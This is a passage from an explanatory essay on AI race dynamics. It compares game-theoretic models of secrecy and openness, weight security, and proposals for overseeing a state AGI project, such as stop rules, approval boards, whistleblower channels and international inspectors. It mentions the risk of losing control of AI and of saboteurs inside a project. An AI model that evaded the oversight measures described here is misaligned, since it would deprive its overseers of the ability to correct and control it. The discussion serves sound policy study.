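| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The zero in the top row arises because a team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it cuts its safety by 0.03, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, but it also loses 0.03 in the half of cases it would have won anyway. That is an average loss of 0.015, so cutting corners isn't worth it. More competitors change this, and with five teams instead of two, the top row becomes 40, 50 and 54 per cent.

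Openness is twice as dangerous as secrecy in the first two rows, but safer in the last row, where cutting corners matters more and the teams are less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement, but their formulas leave out this effect.

Openness is dangerous in the earlier model mainly because the team with the higher score is assumed always to win, however small its lead. Two teams that know they are closely matched will therefore give up almost all their safety for a tiny advantage. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that a team that leads by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without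 limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

For two rivals with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, they find that public information is safer when m is below about 6 and private information is safer above it. When m is low, luck matters a great deal, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety against a close rival, and a weak team that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. Danger generally rises with m whatever the teams know. It also rises if the losing team's tests can cause a disaster, because each team then bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Secrecy has no advantage in extremely decisive races, where the older formulas give a 49 per cent risk of disaster at these values whether or not the capabilities are public.

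Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. The model can describe these cases, but one case for each combination of secrecy and distance is too few to test it.

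The missile gap exposes a weakness in both models. The teams in them may not know each other's capabilities, but they do know the correct odds of what those capabilities might be, which American officials in the late 1950s did not. A secret AI programme could similarly lead other governments to overestimate or underestimate it, and a government that overestimated it might cut its own testing to catch up with an AI system that did not exist.

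It is unclear how decisive a small lead in AI is. Chinese companies have repeatedly come within months of American ones, which suggests that a small lead makes little difference and that openness is safer. Small leads would matter far more if a slightly better model could speed up the development of its successors. Hostility also seems to matter. In a third model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

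### What secrecy protects

Secrecy about a model's weights can prevent serious harm. Once a thief has copied them, nobody can get them back, and a stolen hacking model is as useful to a criminal gang as to its developer. Delaney and Acharya point out that a country that wants to overtake its rivals has to steal their unreleased models, because the released ones are already months old. They cite a RAND scale of AI developers' security, from level 1, enough to stop a hobbyist, to level 5, enough to stop the best-equipped states. In 2025 Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2. An army or a nuclear weapons laboratory has much more experience of keeping out foreign spies. Keeping a hacking model private for a few months can also help defenders, provided software makers can use it in the meantime.

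Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious groups as low under a US national project and high if companies continue much as they do now. A single project can limit who has the model and apply the same safeguards everywhere. But they rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high, because other countries might join the race or attack the project.

A state project would also face less commercial pressure. A company that stops for six months to investigate a strange result may lose customers and investors to a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that a government in control of all frontier development could set one threshold for stopping, without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. This advantage disappears if the government is racing another country. According to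 a book by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### Security with outside checks

A government can protect a model's weights and still let outsiders examine the model. Testers with security clearances could work in the agency's own building and report dangerous behaviour without removing anything from it. Most existing rules and proposals of this kind concern companies. Delaney and Acharya want American developers to tell the government about their most capable internal models, and they want CAISI to test those models earlier in development. They also suggest security clearances for some company staff.

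The European Union requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But the law exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The classified tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026 also cover companies' models.

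Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals are for an American state project. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the project increased its computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of the dangerous abilities on a list. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately. Longer stops would need approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

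A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each major step, such as starting to train a model or letting it use more of the project's systems. The developers would first have to show that the step was safe, much as the designers of an American nuclear reactor must show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make such a case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that had started the project to beat China might find the approval rule the hardest to keep.

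Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a formal way for staff to disagree with their managers. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power stations, a three-person panel reviews such complaints. An AI project could keep employees anonymous by letting someone else present their complaints. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer who had seen a model behave strangely might not be able to prove that the danger was substantial or specific. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

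All these safeguards would operate inside one government, so a rival would have no reason to trust them. Scher's proposals for verifying an international agreement would give foreign governments some assurance. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI laboratories, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's do at every American nuclear power station. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report to the inspectors only whether the code broke the rules, which would protect the laboratory's other secrets. The governments would have to agree on a reviewing system that neither could tamper with, and these checks would miss any laboratory that a government kept secret.

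By late 2026 no government had publicly adopted any of these proposals for a frontier model of its own. The intelligence committees and inspectors general would still oversee a secret American programme, but few of them have the technical staff to judge whether a model is safe. China has published no comparable rules for Qiyuan Lab or any other military AI laboratory.
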